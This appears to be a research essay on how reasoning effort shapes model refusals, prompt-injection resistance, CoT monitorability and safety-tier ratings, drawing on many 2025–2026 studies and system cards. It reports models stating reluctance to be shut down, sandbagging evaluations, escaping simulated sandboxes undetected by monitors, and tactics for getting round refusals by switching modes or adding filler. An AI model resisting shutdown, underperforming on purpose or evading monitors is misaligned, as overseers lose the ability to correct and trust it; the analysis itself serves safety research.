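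The reasoning text shows that, at low effort, gpt-oss-20b understood the request but failed to recognise the harm in 72.7 per cent of runs. That share fell to 21.7 per cent at medium effort and 13.0 per cent at high. In another 20.3 per cent of low-effort runs, it gave a warning but helped anyway. That share fell to 17.7 per cent at medium effort and 10.0 per cent at high.

More reasoning also seems to help a model act on the harm it has recognised. Assuming every safe response came from a run in which the model recognised the harm, it acted on that recognition in about 26 per cent of those runs at low effort, 77 per cent at medium and 88 per cent at high. That assumption inflates the figures, because some safe responses are just poor answers. Fu and colleagues caution that reading the reasoning text can't establish what caused the improvement.

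Another reason for the early gain is that models settle on refusing or complying early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models, including gpt-oss-20b, on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. They cut the reasoning off at various points, had the model answer eight times from each point, and measured how much the answers disagreed:

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

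where q is the share of answers that refuse. The measure is 1 when refusals and compliance are evenly split, and 0 when every answer agrees. After the first 20 per cent of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, which is about what a 95-to-5 split gives. Later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. Some passages appeared to reconsider the decision, but 71 to 92 per cent of these changes of direction had no detectable effect on the answer.

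A simple classifier could often predict the decision even earlier. It used a model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 88 per cent. This seems to conflict with the large effect of effort in Fu and colleagues' tests, but models in those tests had to work out the harmful purpose before they could react to it, so reasoning could contribute more. The system prompt also includes the gpt-oss models' effort level, which they process before they start to reason, so the setting itself may make them more or less likely to refuse.

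### Direct requests

When a request states its purpose openly, reasoning makes little difference even in 2026 models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 harmful prompts with reasoning on and off. Most of the prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe instructions.

| Refused (%) | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5 | 85.0 |
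| GPT-5.3 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0 | 61.5 |

One percentage point here is two prompts, so all four differences could be due to chance. The test is also too small to rule out a real difference of a few points. On indiscriminate weapons, the category closest to biological and chemical misuse, Claude Opus 4.6 refused half the prompts both with and without reasoning, and GPT-5.3 refused 89 per cent without reasoning and 88 per cent with it. These figures are rough because the category had only about ten prompts.

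The style of refusal changed more than the rate did. With reasoning on, the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3 to 8.9 per cent for Qwen3-32B but rose from 9.1 to 14.7 per cent for GPT-5.3.

Reasoning thus helps most when the rule is clear but the model has to work out that it applies. A model needs little reasoning to recognize an openly harmful request. If the request is ambiguous, the model can reason at length and still find no rule against answering. People who want help with a weapon or a cyber attack have good reason to hide their purpose, so a test with only direct requests will probably understate how much reasoning effort affects the way models respond to these people.

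The rule for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads, is also fairly clear. The model should follow its user and ignore the planted text. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that single attempts at such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra 19.4 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3 per cent at medium and 17.6 per cent at high.

### Safety training

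Most of the opposing evidence comes from models that were trained to reason, but not to reason about safety. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) compares chat models with reasoning models made from them by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. The table shows how often each model refused the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test. The last column shows the reasoning model's refusal rate when the researchers forced it to answer without reasoning first.

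| Reasoning model | Original chat model (%) | With reasoning (%) | Reasoning skipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.2 | 37.3 | 79.8 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.0 | 46.0 | 88.5 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 64.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.6 | 89.2 | 99.2 |

The last column helps separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning. OpenThinker-32B lost 49 points when it was trained to reason, but regained 42.5 of them when it answered without reasoning. The trained model could still refuse, but its reasoning usually led it to comply. For s1.1-32B, made from the same chat model, skipping the reasoning recovered only about a third of the loss, so most of the loss probably came from changes to the weights.

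Skipping the reasoning usually also made the models less capable. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 58.1 to 44.4 per cent for OpenThinker-32B and from 71.6 to 41.2 per cent for R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The latter's refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks rose from 28.3 to 89.1 per cent. The change made these models safer both by reducing their capability and by making them refuse more often.

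Learning to reason does not always weaken refusals. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers relied on large-scale reinforcement learning, refused 95.0 and 95.6 per cent of the same requests with reasoning on. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that other models comply because, without safety training, their reasoning puts solving the problem first, however harmful it is.

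Safety training can reverse the effect of longer reasoning. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with two small models (1.5 and 8 billion parameters) that had learned to reason only about science and mathematics. They trained the models on examples of reasoning about safety that were up to 4,000 tokens long. Afterwards, the models responded safely to a larger share of 60 jailbreak prompts as their reasoning grew from 512 to 3,600 tokens.

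Such training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested a small distilled model whose safety ratio was 34.2 per cent when it had to infer the harmful purpose. One form of safety training raised this to 82.3 per cent, but also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent. This trade-off may be avoidable. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, increasing the training set from 500 to 3,000 examples almost eliminated unnecessary refusals.

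Ri and colleagues tested four models with reasoning on and off. Each model made the same decision either way on 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. On the rest, reasoning made gpt-oss-20b refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and made the other three models comply with more of both. None of the four became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of gpt-oss-20b's gain from higher effort in Fu and colleagues' tests may therefore come from general caution, although their analysis of its reasoning suggests that better recognition of harm also contributed.

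### Reasoning that other people can read

Longer reasoning can look much less safe if the evaluator also grades the reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with between 100 and 16,000 tokens to reason with. When the researchers graded the final answers, the models refused harmful requests about as often at every length, and they resisted prompt injection more often as the reasoning got longer, in one model rising from about 35 to 75 per cent. When the researchers looked for harmful content in the reasoning text instead, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell by 20 to 40 per cent as the reasoning got longer.

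A simple calculation explains the fall. If each token has at least a small chance p of starting something harmful, the chance that a chain of L tokens contains harmful content is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that the reasoning contains at least one harmful token is 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. Later reasoning can't remove what the model has already written, so this measure can only get worse with length. A worse score does not show that the model's decisions got worse, because a model that considers a harmful plan and then rejects it would fail this test even though it had done what its developer wanted.

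A model's reasoning may contain harmful instructions that its final answer withholds, and anyone who runs an open model can read that reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' jailbreak test, R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning in 17 per cent of cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' raw reasoning, which removes most of this risk. However, participants in a 2025 competition made o1-preview and o1-mini reveal theirs at least ten times each in under 8,000 attempts.

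Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if the model acts while it reasons, because an unsafe action does its damage even if the final answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues tested this by letting open models call simulated tools in the middle of their reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which one model avoided unsafe calls fell from 100 to about 87 per cent. Because the tools weren't real, the size of the effect in a working agent is uncertain.

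### What models say about being shut down

Reasoning length can also affect what a model says about itself. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models multiple-choice questions about being turned off, for example to make way for a better assistant. The share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 per cent as its reasoning got longer. The share for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek R1's stayed between 71 and 72 per cent.

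Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to dismiss the question and say that it had no sense of self-preservation. With up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, it often expressed reluctance to stop operating, though it also questioned whether this preference was real or simulated. Longer reasoning may have revealed a disposition that didn't show in the short answers, or it may just have given the model more room to write the kind of reflection that the question prompts.

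The 13-point fall is probably larger than the typical effect, because the researchers focused on this set of questions for its clear trend. Results on most of their other safety questions were flat or noisy. But several models gave less desirable answers about corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or change a model) when they went from no reasoning to some. Further reasoning made little difference, as with refusals on short inputs.

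The questions measure stated preferences, and a model that says it would rather keep running has not tried to prevent a shutdown. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths. This is also sensible for tests of conduct, since Claude Sonnet 4's answers after short reasoning would not have predicted its answers after long reasoning.

### How researchers changed the amount of reasoning

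Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in how they changed the amount of reasoning. Fu and colleagues used effort levels that OpenAI had trained the models to follow, which is close to what a user does with a slider. Wu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at a fixed length, or added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Zhao and colleagues took models that had learned to reason and made them skip the reasoning altogether.

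Forcing a model to stop or continue reasoning can put it in a situation its training never covered, and the fall in MMLU-Pro scores suggests this affects more than safety. The developer of a commercial fast mode can train it to answer well and refuse properly without reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant, for instance, resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.1 Thinking. The forced experiments help explain why a model complies, but they don't reliably predict how a particular fast product will behave.

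Tests of models released in 2026 support two of the results. Reasoning made little difference to how Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 responded to direct requests, as with the open models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2025. It also gave GPT-5.6 Terra some protection against prompt injection, though much less than in the 2025 experiments. The attacker in the 2026 test had trained against that model, which may be one reason the gain was smaller.

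The largest effects all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. They include the gpt-oss models' gains on inferred purposes, the losses in distilled models, and the change in Claude Sonnet 4's statements about being turned off. Fu and colleagues' comparison of effort levels is the most useful experiment to repeat on current models, with harmless tasks at each level as a control. The tests should include models that can reason without writing much down, because a low effort setting may limit their judgement less than it limited gpt-oss's.

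## Does a fast default mode carry less risk?

Because less reasoning can weaken refusals as well as ability, a lower capability score is not enough to show that a fast default mode carries less risk than a deliberative mode. The argument needs five premises:

1. The fast mode is less capable as deployed, with the effort level that its users actually get.
2. Users cannot raise its effort, or make up for the missing reasoning with a scaffold.
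3. It refuses harmful requests as reliably as the deliberative mode.
4. Wider use of the fast mode does not cancel the gain.
5. The gap in capability lasts as models improve.

The argument can hold even if some of these assumptions are false. For example, a fast mode that refuses less often may still give less help with harmful tasks overall if it is much less capable. But if users can easily turn the fast mode into the deliberative one, the capability gap does not reduce the risk.

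### The case of GPT-5.5 Instant

The best documented example is GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast ChatGPT model that OpenAI released in May 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the company calls it the first Instant model that it has treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology and chemistry. (The card describes it as the first in each category taken separately, which is hard to square with the GPT-5.1 addendum, where OpenAI applied its High rating in biology to Instant and Thinking alike.)

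OpenAI based Instant's cyber rating on three tests at xhigh effort, although it deploys the model at low effort. One test used professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, scored by pass@12. In another, CVE-Bench, the model had to break into 34 web applications without seeing their source code, and OpenAI averaged single attempts to measure consistency. Instant scored above GPT-5.4 Thinking and below GPT-5.5 Thinking on both of these tests.

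The last test was a cyber range with 13 scenarios. Instant passed ten, GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 12 and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed nine. OpenAI concluded that Instant closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it already treated as High, and gave Instant the same rating. It also judged Instant "significantly less capable" than GPT-5.5 Thinking, mainly because Instant did poorly on long tasks.

Only two scenarios separate Instant from GPT-5.5 Thinking on the range, so the result is weaker evidence of a gap than the percentages make it seem. Instant failed Basic Command and Control, in which the agent has to find a usable communication channel from a machine it has entered. But it passed Medium Command and Control, a version with more steps, so the failure may have been bad luck. Instant also failed a scenario in which the agent has to learn a network's detection rules and work around them without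 setting off too many defences. That failure is easier to read as a real weakness, because planning before acting should help with such a task.

The range may also hide a larger difference in reliability. A model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. A model with a 20 per cent chance of success in each trial will pass 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶), so it scores almost the same as a model that succeeds every time. But an attacker who gets only one try would have a 20 per cent chance of success with the first model and would always succeed with the second.

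OpenAI did not run its AI self-improvement tests on Instant. It rated Instant below High on the reasoning that it was less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general tests. This is a reasonable way to set an upper limit, but it assumes that Instant is also less capable at AI self-improvement.

### The size of the gap in the deployed product

OpenAI states no low-effort scores in the text of the card, so the gap between the two products as people use them is unmeasured. What it published is a gap between two models. The two are easy to confuse, and a short formula separates them. If S is a model's score on a test, then

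deployed gap = [S(Thinking) − S(Instant at xhigh)] + [S(Instant at xhigh) − S(Instant at low)]

On the cyber range, the first bracket is 15.4 points. The second bracket, the effect of lowering Instant's effort, is missing.

When Sun and colleagues tested the GPT-5.6 family on Terminal-Bench, raising effort from low to xhigh added from 6 points (Sol) to 21 points (Luna). If Instant lost as much on the cyber range, the deployed gap would be between 21 and 37 points. This range is only a guess, because it comes from other models on a harmless benchmark. The loss could be close to zero on easier attacks, since GPT-6 Astra later solved all of ExploitBench at the lowest effort OpenAI tried.

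Instant's biology results varied by test. It beat the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. On the tacit-knowledge questions it performed much like OpenAI's other recent models, scoring just above the expert mark if refusals count as correct and below it if they don't. On TroubleshootingBench it scored below both the comparison models and the 36.4 per cent expert mark. A fast model may therefore answer knowledge questions about as well as a deliberative one but be worse at working out why an experiment failed. OpenAI doesn't state the effort level for these tests, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from less reasoning.

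The first premise, that the fast mode is less capable, is probably true of GPT-5.5 Instant, and more clearly so for long attacks than for questions about biology. The size of the difference is unknown, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

### Raising the effort or replacing the reasoning

The simplest way around a fast default is to change the effort setting or choose a different model, which programmers and anyone who pays for a subscription can do. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its strongest model at the time, OpenAI said that access would extend within days to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, and to programmers.

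With adaptive reasoning, a provider that sets effort low does not fix how much the model reasons. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, notes that Anthropic's effort setting is coarse and that nobody can predict precisely when the model will reason.

Some people have only the fast mode, for instance because they use another company's app built on it. They can ask the model to work through the problem in its visible answer, which would replace some of the hidden reasoning. Even text with no content can help. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes experiments from September 2026 in which Astra had to answer without any written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The experimenters set effort to low and told the model to give the answer as the first token of its reply, and it used no reasoning tokens.

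They then added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12.4 points, from 77.1 to about 89.5 per cent, which removed more than half of the errors. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose by 3.7 points. The numbers are unrelated to the problem, but they presumably help because the model does some computation at every token it reads, so more tokens allow more computation before it has to answer. Filler is not a general substitute for reasoning. Scores on one test of strategic behaviour fell by as much as 14 points, and the experiments did not try filler on hacking or laboratory questions. But a user can add filler without access to the effort setting.

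Repeated attempts can make up for a fast mode's lower success rate. Suppose a fast mode finds a working exploit in 20 per cent of attempts and a deliberative mode in 60 per cent. Five independent attempts with the fast mode have a 67 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), which is higher than the chance from one deliberative attempt. Repetition helps much less in biology, where the user can't quickly check which attempt was right.

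Even in cyber, repeated attempts don't always succeed. Instant failed three range scenarios in all 16 trials at xhigh effort. A good scaffold might break such a scenario into steps short enough for a fast model and feed the results back to it, but no published test shows whether this would let Instant at low effort match Thinking.

The second premise is therefore false for anyone who can switch modes. It is partly true for people who can use only the fast mode, more so in biology than in cyber.

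### Refusals and the break-even point

OpenAI also measured how often the two models handled difficult biology requests safely, either by refusing or by giving an answer too general to act on. It tested them on real conversations and on synthetic requests written to be easy or hard to handle. Instant did badly on the synthetic requests, so OpenAI reran them with the product's automated conversation monitors. The last column of the table is Instant's failure rate divided by Thinking's.

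| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking, share safe | GPT-5.5 Instant, share safe | Ratio of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, model alone | 0.996 | 0.989 | 2.8 |
| Easy synthetic, model alone | 0.980 | 0.944 | 2.8 |
| Hard synthetic, model alone | 0.813 | 0.481 | 2.8 |
| Easy synthetic, with monitors | 0.995 | 0.993 | 1.4 |
| Hard synthetic, with monitors | 0.949 | 0.923 | 1.5 |

On the hard requests, Instant alone gave a prohibited answer 51.9 per cent of the time, and Thinking 18.7 per cent. The ratio is about 2.8 on all three sets, although rounding makes it uncertain for real conversations, where failures were rare. These are challenging cases that OpenAI selected or wrote, and ordinary traffic would produce far fewer failures.

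The monitors stopped about 85 per cent of the prohibited answers that Instant would have given to hard requests, against 73 per cent for Thinking. Instant's prohibited answers may have been more blatant and so easier to catch, though OpenAI offers no explanation. With monitors on, Instant gave prohibited answers 7.7 per cent of the time and Thinking 5.1 per cent, a ratio of 1.5.

The card doesn't show whether the low effort setting is to blame, because Instant and Thinking differ in more than effort and OpenAI doesn't report the effort level in the refusal tests. Low effort could contribute, since Fu and colleagues found that models with little reasoning often miss a harmful purpose that they have to infer. Training matters too. GPT-5.4 Thinking handled 0.894 of the hard requests safely on its own, so the deliberative model also got worse from one version to the next.

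For the fast mode to be less risky per harmful request, its lower ability has to outweigh its extra failures. As before, the chance of useful help is (1 − r) × a, where a is ability and r now also counts requests that the monitors stop. The fast mode carries less risk only if

a(fast) / a(deliberative) < (1 − r(deliberative)) / (1 − r(fast))

For the hard biology requests, the right-hand side is 0.187/0.519, or 0.36, for the models alone, so Instant's answers would have to be at least 64 per cent less useful than Thinking's to break even. With monitors, the ratio is 0.051/0.077, or 0.66, and they would have to be at least 34 per cent less useful. If Thinking's answers were useful 60 per cent of the time, Instant's would have to be useful less than 22 per cent of the time without monitors, or less than 40 per cent with them.

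It is doubtful that Instant meets even the lower threshold. It scored close to OpenAI's other recent models on the tacit-knowledge questions, which would put the ratio of abilities near 1 and make Instant the riskier model. The TroubleshootingBench results are more favourable to Instant. OpenAI's later models score about 48 per cent on that test. If GPT-5.5 Thinking did as well, Instant would break even at about 32 per cent once monitors are taken into account, but OpenAI says only that Instant scored below 36.4 per cent. Scores on questions are also a poor measure of practical usefulness, and lower effort in the deployed product may reduce Instant's ability further.

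In cyber, by contrast, Instant responded more safely than Thinking, and it was also less capable. It responded safely to 97.8% of test cases drawn from real use, against 92.8% for Thinking, and to 100% of synthetic cases, against 97.5%. On the real cases, it failed less than a third as often. If cyber range scores measured ability, Instant's chance of giving useful help with a cyber attack would be about a quarter of Thinking's (a failure ratio of 0.31 times a range score ratio of 0.83). This estimate is only illustrative, because a model gets credit on the range for one success in 16 trials, and the refusal tests cover a much wider mix of requests.

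It is unclear why the two fields differ. Programmers use Thinking for professional work, so OpenAI may have trained it to accept more legitimate security tasks, which may also lead it to accept some harmful ones. Instant may also refuse more harmless security requests, but the card doesn't report how often either model does this.

Instant also resisted jailbreaks less well than the earlier GPT-5.3 Instant in conversations where an attacker adapts and escalates over several turns, a weakness that the single-request scores would not show. OpenAI calls this result directional because it is still changing the test.

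### How many harmful requests each mode receives

A default mode may receive many more harmful requests simply because more people use it. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as ChatGPT's most used model in 2025, but the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant gives no usage figures, let alone the number of harmful requests sent to each model. The calculation can at least show how many would be too many. If M is the number of harmful requests a mode receives, the total amount of useful help it gives is

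total = M × (1 − r) × a

The table shows how many harmful requests the fast mode could receive, for each one sent to the deliberative mode, before its total exceeded the deliberative mode's. The calculation uses refusal results for hard biology requests and for cyber cases drawn from real use.

| Usefulness of fast mode relative to deliberative mode | Biology, model alone | Biology, with monitors | Cyber, model alone |
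|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 1.4 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 50 per cent | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 80 per cent | 0.45 | 0.8 | 4.1 |

In biology, even a fast mode that was only half as useful would lose its advantage if it received a third more harmful requests than the deliberative mode. A default mode could easily receive more than that. In cyber, the fast mode could receive many more harmful requests before it lost its advantage.

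Whether this comparison matters depends on what would happen without the fast default. If OpenAI gave the same people Thinking instead, they would presumably send much the same requests, and only the risk per request would change. M therefore counts against the fast mode only to the extent that the mode attracts misuse that would not otherwise occur. A model cheap enough to offer free to everyone might attract such misuse, but part of its large share of harmful requests would come from people who would have asked any chatbot.

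Adding up useful answers also treats them as equally important. One person who gets help with the hardest step of growing a pathogen could do far more damage than thousands who each learn a little about explosives. For severe harm, the distribution of skill and intent among users probably matters more than the total number of useful answers. People with a serious plan may also be less likely than others to stay with the default mode. The fourth premise remains unsettled without data on who asks what.

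### Reasoning without visible text

The gap between fast and deliberative modes will shrink if models learn to do more reasoning steps in the computation behind each token. Evidence from late 2026 suggests this is happening quickly.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind it (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). One of the institute's tests was mathematics without written working, which it had also used for GPT-6 Astra's system card. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the results (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).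 Earlier models had only solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes at most.

The September experiments with Astra covered more subjects and reached a similar but less certain figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50 per cent time horizon without reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. With neither model using reasoning, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks.

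The 19-minute estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. The experiment added these because Astra scored so well on the existing benchmarks that a direct fit gave 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. One commenter objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption. The reply was that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so success on tasks that take days would be surprising. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, all well above GPT-5.5's central estimate, though the margin of error for GPT-5.5 extends to about an hour.

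Horizons without written reasoning grew faster than expected. Using data up to April 2026, the benchmark team had forecast that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra reached or came close to that level within five months.

A fast mode has more to gain on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 89 per cent without reasoning, against 64 for GPT-5.5, so written reasoning could add at most 11 points. The score for predicting a program's output rose from 54 to 98 per cent. But Astra solved only 31 per cent of sudoku puzzles, which require a long series of dependent steps. Two sets of short security tasks were easy for both models, so the results can't be used to judge how either would perform on harder attacks.

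Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied OpenAI's models and found that reasoning without written steps improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and developers try to lower it in the first and largest stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. A developer who builds a better base model will therefore tend to get a more capable fast mode, even without aiming for one.

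draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same link and asks every leading laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes each token through some of the same layers several times, which lets it compute for longer without writing more. If that is right, part of Astra's jump came from a change of design, and the next model may not repeat it.

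None of this shows that the gap will close, because deliberative modes are improving too. A fast mode could become far more capable and still be just as far behind. Long reasoning and many actions still add a great deal of capability. In the September experiments, Astra's 80 per cent horizon without reasoning was only about 1.5 minutes, whereas the best models with a large token budget complete cyber tasks that take experts many hours (at the same 80 per cent level, though on different tasks).

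A long agentic attack, though, consists of many short steps, and a model that can do a few minutes' worth of thinking without writing it down may lose little on each one. OpenAI's results already show that a fast model can quickly reach a level that once required a deliberative one. GPT-5.5 Instant, at xhigh effort, matched the previous version's Thinking model in cyber capability. A fast mode can become dangerous by any fixed standard even if it stays well behind the best model available.

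### Less for a monitor to read

The five premises concern only people who misuse a model. A model may also act against its developer's wishes, and a fast mode makes this harder to detect because it gives a monitor little reasoning to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models become easier to monitor as they reason for longer, and that a monitor does far worse when it sees only actions and final answers.

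The September experiments also used Astra as a monitor. With false alarms held to 1.5 per cent, Astra caught 99 per cent of the misbehaviour in one set of agent records when it could read the agent's reasoning and actions, but only 54 per cent when it could read just the actions. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Astra in each condition, so a better monitor did not make up for the missing reasoning.

AISI tested a monitor of this limited kind against models it had told to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网科技 reports, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alert. The rate for earlier models was below 15 per cent. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so about 16 per cent of all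 runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Deliberative modes are losing some of this advantage. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI acknowledges in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write down incriminating information. Written reasoning is still useful, but it provides less assurance than it used to.

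The loss is smaller for misuse. A monitor for dangerous biology can check the user's question and the model's answer in either mode, which is probably why OpenAI's monitors worked well on Instant. The loss is greatest when a fast model works as an agent with tools.

### Casual misuse and determined actors

The argument that a fast default mode carries less risk is stronger for casual misusers, who use whatever mode opens by default and give up after a few refusals, than for determined actors, who compare modes, pay for access and keep trying.

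| Premise | Casual misuse | Determined actor |
|---|---|---|
| The fast mode is less capable as deployed | Probably true, by an unknown amount | Matters only if the actor has no other mode |
| Users cannot restore the missing reasoning | Mostly true, because they don't try | False for anyone who can switch modes |
| It refuses as reliably | For GPT-5.5, false in biology and true in cyber | The same, but repeated attempts reduce the difference |
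| Wider use does not cancel the gain | Unknown | Largely irrelevant, because the number of casual users doesn't affect what this actor can do |
| The gap lasts | Uncertain, with fast modes improving quickly | Uncertain, and less important |

For casual misuse, a fast default plausibly lowers the risk of help with cyber attacks. In biology, the evidence on GPT-5.5 Instant suggests the opposite, unless the deployed model is at least a third less useful than Thinking even with monitors running. A score for Instant at low effort on OpenAI's existing biology tests would do much to settle this and would be easy to produce.

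Refusals protect less well against repeated attempts in either mode. If a person sent ten different hard biology requests, and each had the failure rate that OpenAI measured with monitors on, at least one would get through 55 per cent of the time with Instant and 41 per cent with Thinking. With fifty requests, the figures would be 98 and 93 per cent. These calculations assume that the requests are independent, which real requests are not, and OpenAI would have a good chance of noticing and banning the account first. Expert attackers may not need so many tries. AISI took six hours to find a jailbreak that worked across GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but that AISI could not verify the final version.

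A determined actor can also use both modes. If Thinking refuses a biology question, the person might ask Instant instead, then bring the answer back to Thinking as part of a harmless-looking problem that needs more reasoning. At each step, they can get at least as much help as the more helpful mode provides. Adding a fast mode to a product that already offers a deliberative one therefore cannot reduce the risk from this person, and may increase it if the fast mode refuses less reliably.

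## Which effort level should decide a model's safety tier?

A safety tier based only on a model's fast mode will be too low if users can switch to its deliberative mode. Testing at the highest effort setting avoids that mistake, but an attacker with money can go beyond the tested effort by paying for more attempts, subagents or weeks of running time. Evaluators have to limit how much effort they test, and that limit can determine the model's tier.

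### Four candidate rules

A developer could rate the model at maximum effort, rate each mode as deployed, rate the whole product, or rate the performance that a stated sum of money can buy. Suppose a tier begins at 50 per cent on some hacking test. The invented scores in the table show how the same model could fall above or below that threshold, depending on which option the developer chooses.

| Rule | What the evaluator runs | Score (%) | Reaches the tier? |
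|---|---|---|---|
| Each mode as deployed | The fast default, at low effort | 35 | No |
| Maximum effort | The same weights at the highest setting, one attempt | 48 | No |
| Whole product | Both modes, with the user free to switch between them | 53 | Yes |
| A stated sum | Whatever arrangement of runs $10,000 can buy | 66 | Yes |

Each rule takes the best score from a set of permitted configurations:

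capability = max S(c), for all c in the permitted set

Here c is a configuration (a choice of mode, effort, tools and number of attempts), and S(c) is its score. The rules differ only in which configurations they permit.

The argument for basing the tier on maximum effort is that one round of tests roughly covers every lower setting of the same weights and stays valid when the developer changes the default. It also covers use by a thief who copies the weights and runs them at any setting. The main weakness is that the developer chooses the maximum. A company could remove its top setting and record a lower score for the same weights, or add a higher setting after testing.

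High effort may also give a model more room to work out that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about the same thing in the next version's biology tests, where the model showed more awareness of being tested and scored slightly lower on the tests for the High threshold. Neither finding shows that a model held back on its own initiative, but a maximum-effort score shows the upper limit of a model's capability only if the model tried to do well.

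Rating each mode as deployed ties safeguards to what people use. A student on a weak free model would not run into refusals designed for the strongest system, and the developer would have a reason to keep the default effort level modest. The rule makes most sense when the fast mode has its own weights and its users cannot raise the effort. Otherwise, users can switch out of the rated setting in a second. Rating every mode also takes a lot of testing, because two models with five effort levels each, with and without tools, make 20 configurations, and every new default needs another round.

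Rating the whole product deals directly with switching between models, and GPT-5 was a natural candidate for such a rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the router took account of explicit intent, so a user could reach the deliberative model by writing "think hard about this". Smaller versions of both models took over once users had used up their allowance. Users couldn't be sure which model's rating applied to the next answer. The drawback of a product-wide rating is that the most capable component sets the tier, so the smallest model gets the same safeguards as the largest. The rating is also of little use to programmers, who call a model directly without going through the router.

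A rule could set a model's tier by what it can do in any configuration costing up to a fixed sum, since money is what attackers actually have. The rule would not depend on effort menus or product names, and outsiders could use it to compare companies. OpenAI's definitions would allow such a rule. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks when given only a goal. The definition sets no price limit, so a model that needs $1,000 and one that needs $10 million would both meet it. Choosing the sum and testing at it would be difficult. The rating would also go out of date as prices fall, since halving the price of tokens doubles the number the same sum buys.

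### OpenAI's ratings before August 2026

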